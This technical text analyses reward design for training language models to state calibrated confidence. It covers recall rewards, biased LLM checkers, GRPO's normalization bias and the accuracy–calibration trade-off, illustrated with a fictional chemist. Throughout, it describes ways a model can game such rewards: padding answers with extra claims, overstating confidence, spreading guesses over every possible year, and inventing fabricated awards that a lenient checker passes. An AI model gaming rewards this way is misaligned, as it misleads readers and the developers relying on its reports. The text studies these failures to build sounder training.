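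Rewarding recall alone encourages padding, because extra claims can raise the score but never lower it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this for rewards based on a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. It adds a second reward that requires each part of the answer to be correct and, according to the rubric, necessary. This second reward targets trivial claims and repetition, which a penalty per claim can't do, but it depends on the rubric covering everything worth saying.

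Stated confidence creates another problem that none of these recall rewards is designed to handle. A reference list contains only true claims, so if the credit for covering one grows with the stated confidence, the model scores better by overstating its confidence. If the credit ignores confidence, a model asked to date an event from the 1920s can name every year from 1920 to 1929 at 10% each and be sure of covering the right one.

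#### Questions that the model can't choose

Set questions avoid that difficulty, because a reader has to divide one unit of probability among the possible answers. They also lower the score of a biography that leaves claims out. Suppose the questions always cover Ödmark's birthplace, doctorate and medal, and the reward is the total score divided by three, whether or not the biography mentions all of them. With 2qv − q², a biography that makes all three claims still averages 0.40, but one that gives only the birthplace now scores 0.27.

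The model can still choose what to claim about anything the questions don't cover. Someone also has to write the questions and find the answers, which is easy for trivia but hard for questions about a little-known chemist. If the same questions come up for every biography, the model can learn to answer those and neglect the rest. A large hidden pool of questions, with more about the facts readers care about most, would reduce this problem.

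#### Weighing each claim by what it adds

A scoring rule could also measure how much a claim improves on the reader's own guess. Let b be the reader's probability for the claim beforehand. The reward is the score for the stated confidence minus the score that b would have received. Since b doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the rule stays proper. Under the Brier score, an honest claim with confidence p earns (p − b)² on average.

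Suppose a reader thinks that Ödmark is equally likely to have taken her doctorate in any of 50 years, including the whole of the 1920s:

| Claim | Chance true | Reader's guess | Gain, Brier | Gain, log (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Born in Uppsala, stated a second time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctorate in the 1920s | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| Doctorate in 1924 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1.68 |

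Trivial and repeated claims now earn nothing, provided the reader's guess is updated after each claim. The vaguer claim, the decade, still scores higher under the Brier score, but the exact year scores higher under the log score because that rule gives much more credit for raising a very small probability. The model could also give both, with the decade at 0.9 and the year at 0.6, as the Haymarket list does with its two versions of the killings.

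None of the studies here trains a model this way. Doing so would require a good estimate of what readers already know, and the reward still wouldn't measure relevance. Few people who ask about Ödmark know much about the chemistry of indigo, so a paragraph on indigo chemistry would get a high reward even if it didn't help answer their question.

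## What does the model learn if the checker or the training method is biased?

A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence only if the checker labels claims correctly and training finds the confidence with the best expected score. The checker is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. GRPO, one of the most common training algorithms, can push confidences to extremes even when the scoring rule is proper.

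### What wrong labels do to confidence

Suppose the checker passes a false claim with probability a and rejects a true one with probability b. A claim with chance p of being true then passes with probability

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The reward depends on the label and not on the truth, so this is the confidence that gets the best expected score. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, it comes to 0.10 + 0.85p:

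| True chance | Best confidence to state | Extra Brier penalty for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.002 |
| 0.90 (birthplace) | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 (doctorate) | 0.61 | 0.0001 |
| 0.20 (medal) | 0.27 | 0.005 |

All the confidences move towards a/(a + b), which is 0.67 here. The damage is small, and the claims stay in the same order as long as a + b is below 1. Anyone who knows the error rates a and b can undo the shift by subtracting a from the stated confidence and dividing the result by 1 − a − b, which turns 0.27 back into 0.20.

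*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies the same correction to the labels during training. With the error rates above, a pass counts as 1.06 instead of 1, and a fail as −0.12 instead of 0. These values average out to the correct label, so when they are used as v in 2qv − q², the model again scores best on average by stating its true confidence. The paper tested the correction on rewards for right answers in mathematics, not on confidence. When labels were deliberately corrupted with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, corrected runs did better than uncorrected ones and came close to runs with perfect labels.

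Noise also weakens the training signal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which leaves 85% of it in the example. A KL penalty of the same strength then keeps the model closer to the reference model.

### When the errors depend on the kind of claim

The correction relies on the checker having the same error rate on every kind of claim. If the checker passes 55% of false claims about awards but only 5% of other false claims, and awards make up a tenth of all false claims, it still passes 10% of false claims overall. With b still at 0.05, the best confidence for Ödmark's medal is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.63, and for her doctorate it is 0.59.

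The model learns to give the medal claim higher confidence than the doctorate claim, although the medal claim is only a third as likely to be true. The reader's extra Brier penalty on the medal claim is 0.43² = 0.18, nearly 40 times the penalty when errors were uniform. Correcting with the average error rates doesn't help, because the medal claim still gets the higher confidence, 0.62 compared with 0.58 for the doctorate claim.

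If the same checker then evaluates the model, the evaluation won't reveal this bias. The checker passes 63% of claims like the one about the medal, so a model that states 0.63 looks perfectly calibrated. A well-calibrated model that states 0.20 looks underconfident by 43 points, so a developer relying on this evaluation would choose the wrong model.

Biased labels can also change which claims a model makes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false answers. Under 2qv − q², even a fabricated award earns 0.55² = 0.30 on average, almost as much as the doctorate's 0.35, so the model can raise its score by inventing more medals for Ödmark.

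### How often checkers are wrong

You can't work out a and b from a checker's overall accuracy alone. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested a language model as a judge on 500 claims and found it 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones. Suppose 80% of the claims in the long answers were true. If the judge's only mistakes on those answers were passing false claims, then a = 0.30, and the best confidence for the medal is 0.44. If its only mistakes were failing true claims, then b = 0.075, and the best confidence is 0.19.

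*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 checkers decide whether a document supports a statement, using examples from 14 public benchmarks. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed and mistaken verdicts for each label and averages over the labels. With no examples in the prompt, scores ranged from 67.2 for Llama 3.1 8B to 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmarks had roughly balanced labels, so a score of 67 means about a third of the verdicts were wrong. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, training on such a checker's verdicts would move a confidence of 0.9 to 0.64 and one of 0.2 to 0.40.

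These tests were hard because Seo and colleagues had removed statements that closely copied the document. Newer models probably do better, but Seo and colleagues point out that developers often use small checkers for rewards because running a large model on every training example costs too much.

Some of the human labels were also unreliable. Of 1,749 examples, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous, such as a claim of "1000" when the document gives 1000.3. A checker has to decide such cases, and the model then learns the checker's habit. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B often marked claims false because of any rounding, and Qwen3 marked claims false mostly because of minor rounding. Training on these verdicts would teach a model to doubt its round numbers. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*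 (2025) also found that checkers made more errors on statements of fact than on opinions.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on how a checker's accuracy varies with the kind of claim. The study collected 170 answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and three professional annotators judged each of the 1,913 claims. About a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and most of the rest gave related information. All six models tested as checkers were less accurate on the direct answers, so their labels are worst for the claims readers care about most. The overall score doesn't show this because the other claims outnumber the direct answers.

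In their data, the annotators found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 without enough information to decide. A reward that counts only supported claims as true treats all 559 as false. If those claims are true as often as the settled ones (79% of the time), a checker that always agreed with the annotators would still reject about a third of the true claims. The best-scoring confidence for Ödmark's birthplace would then be about 0.61. Missing evidence is likely to be more common for obscure people, so this error depends on the kind of claim too.

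A developer could correct for this by using human labels to measure a and b separately for each kind of claim, but the labels are expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim. If a is near 0.10, estimating it to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 false claims. In their data, 13% of claims were refuted, so a developer would need to label about 1,100 claims of each kind, for about $8,000 per kind.

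### Labels from GPT-4o and from the model itself

LoVeC, the method that puts a confidence tag after each sentence, offers a rare comparison of two checkers. Zhang and colleagues normally used GPT-4o to rate the sentences for DPO. In a further test, a copy of Llama 3 8B rated its own sentences with the same web evidence. GRPO needs ratings throughout training, which would have made GPT-4o too expensive, so those runs always used the Llama copy. The results are for fixed WildHallu text:

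| Source of training labels | Method | ECE | Brier score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152 | 0.091 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4o | DPO | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3 8B | GRPO | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.570 |

For DPO, switching from GPT-4o's labels to Llama's doubled the ECE and slightly lowered the rank correlation. The ECE was still less than half that of LUQ, the method based on agreement between samples. For supervised fine-tuning, Llama's labels gave a lower ECE than GPT-4o's, perhaps because they happened to offset the method's overconfidence.

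GPT-4o also did the grading, which favours the models that trained on its labels. The GRPO result is more informative because it used different checkers for training and grading. The GRPO model's low ECE suggests that it didn't just learn the quirks of its training checker. However, both checkers read the same web pages, so the grading would still miss mistakes due to missing or wrong evidence.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two human annotators on 312 sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.91 between the annotators. So GPT-4o puts sentences in much the same order as people do, but a rank correlation doesn't depend on the level of the ratings. A checker that rated most sentences two points too high could have just as high a correlation, and a model trained with it would learn to be overconfident.

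### How GRPO can exaggerate confidence

Even with perfect labels, the training algorithm can introduce a bias. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division makes a proper scoring rule reward exaggeration.

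They consider a model that states a probability for an event, where every confidence in the group gets its score from the same outcome. Let S(q, 1) be the score for confidence q if the event happens and S(q, 0) if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average scores in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations. The expected advantage is approximately

p × [S(q, 1) − μ₁] ÷ σ₁ + (1 − p) × [S(q, 0) − μ₀] ÷ σ₀

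Without the divisions by σ₁ and σ₀, this would be highest at q = p. But above 0.5, the log score varies more when the event doesn't happen, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁, and dividing by σ₀ shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

Suppose the model states 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for Ödmark's doctorate in three samples, and the true chance is 0.6. The log score gives:

| Stated confidence | Expected advantage, no division | Expected advantage, with division |
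|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.006 | −0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | −0.008 | 0.20 |

Without the division, training favours the honest 0.6. With it, training favours 0.7, and the next group will probably contain higher confidences.

This doesn't stop at 0.7. When the confidences in a group are close together, any smooth scoring rule is nearly a straight line between them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the line's slope. Take a confidence that is z standard deviations above the group's average. Its advantage is about z if the claim is true and −z if it is false, which averages (2p − 1)z. So training favours higher confidence whenever p is above 0.5 and lower confidence whenever p is below 0.5, however extreme the confidence already is. Scoring by the absolute difference between confidence and outcome has the same effect. (Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias with the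 Brier score in simulations, but left a general proof to others.)

The experiments match this. In the first, a very simple model had to learn how often the answer was "yes" in each of 20 categories, using 10,000 invented yes-or-no questions. The rate differed by category. In the second, Qwen3 4B predicted whether switching down a gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a cell. All the runs used the log score. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others and leaves out GRPO's division step.

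| Algorithm | Invented data: ECE | AUROC | Gene data: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the invented data, the model trained with GRPO assigned the highest available probability to every category whose true probability was above 0.5 and the lowest to every category below it. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so it was about the same for all four algorithms, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

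The gene result for GRPO comes from late in training, after its reward on validation data had started to fall, so stopping earlier might have limited the damage. The simple remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, or to use RLOO or PPO.

LoVeC used GRPO with division by the standard deviation and still reached an ECE of 0.025. A likely reason is that each sample is a whole paragraph containing several sentences with different ratings, and the division applies to the paragraph's reward. The standard deviation then depends little on whether any one sentence is true, so dividing by it doesn't particularly shrink the penalty for false claims. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the bias should be strongest for short answers that the model repeats in every sample, because those samples are either all true or all false.

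### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (ICML 2026) that training for accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict, even when the reward looks sensible. Suppose a model is overconfident but still tends to be surer of its right answers. Training for accuracy makes those answers more likely, which raises the model's average confidence, but calibration requires that average to fall. Ma and colleagues prove that the two training updates then point in partly opposite directions.

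The proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed, but accuracy also rises. Suppose the model gives right answers a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Moving 10% of its answers from wrong to right raises its average confidence by 0.01 and its accuracy by 0.10, so its overconfidence shrinks. In general, such a shift can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because the two confidences can't differ by more than 1. The conflict exists for an update that only adjusts confidence towards the model's current accuracy, but it doesn't follow that better accuracy makes calibration worse.

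Their measurements are mixed on this point. After GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers, Qwen3 8B's overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when calculated from its word probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when calculated from its stated confidence. The AUROC for stated confidence also fell, though, from 0.609 to 0.532.

Their method, DCPO, has the model write its answer and then a confidence. The reward for a right answer updates only the answer, and the reward for confidence updates only the confidence. CURE instead separates the two goals into stages. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems, all with stated confidence:

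| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR (right answers and Brier score together) | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that RLCR lowers accuracy. For mathematics, they cite the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, where RLCR got 32.8% right and GRPO got 40.0%. Averaged over all five sets, the difference is less than one point, though GRPO reached 60.4% when its confidence came from word probabilities. The last two rows of the table are better evidence for separate updates, because the rest of the method stays the same.

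DCPO's confidence reward isn't proper, as Tan and colleagues point out. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes the answer's own label with the share of right answers in its group. If 60% of the group is right and the two parts count equally, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which answers are right gets the highest average reward by stating the median target, 0.8, although its chance of being right is 0.6. With the squared difference, the best confidence would be 0.6, so DCPO might work better with that reward. Using the group's share makes the target less noisy, and without it DCPO's accuracy fell to 58.7%.

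Under Tan and colleagues' non-hackable rewards, the most accurate answer with an honest confidence earns the highest expected reward, which partly counters the claim of a conflict. Problems can still arise during training, as Ma and colleagues describe.

More recent experiments suggest that joint training can lower accuracy only slightly. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps RLCR's reward but has the model state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the method penalises the squared difference between the two confidences. If it is wrong, the penalty is the square of the confidence in the reasoning. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B trained this way got 56.5% right with an ECE of 0.18, compared with 56.9% and 0.40 after training for right answers alone, and 54.8% and 0.22 with RLCR. Joint training lowered accuracy by half a point for Qwen3 8B and by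 2.8 points for a version of Llama 8B.

The extra penalties also stop the reward from being proper. If both have a weight of 1, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns the highest expected reward when the model states a confidence of 0.48. Part of RL-ARC's better calibration may therefore come from one bias offsetting another. That helps while models are overconfident, but a model that was already well calibrated would learn to understate its confidence.
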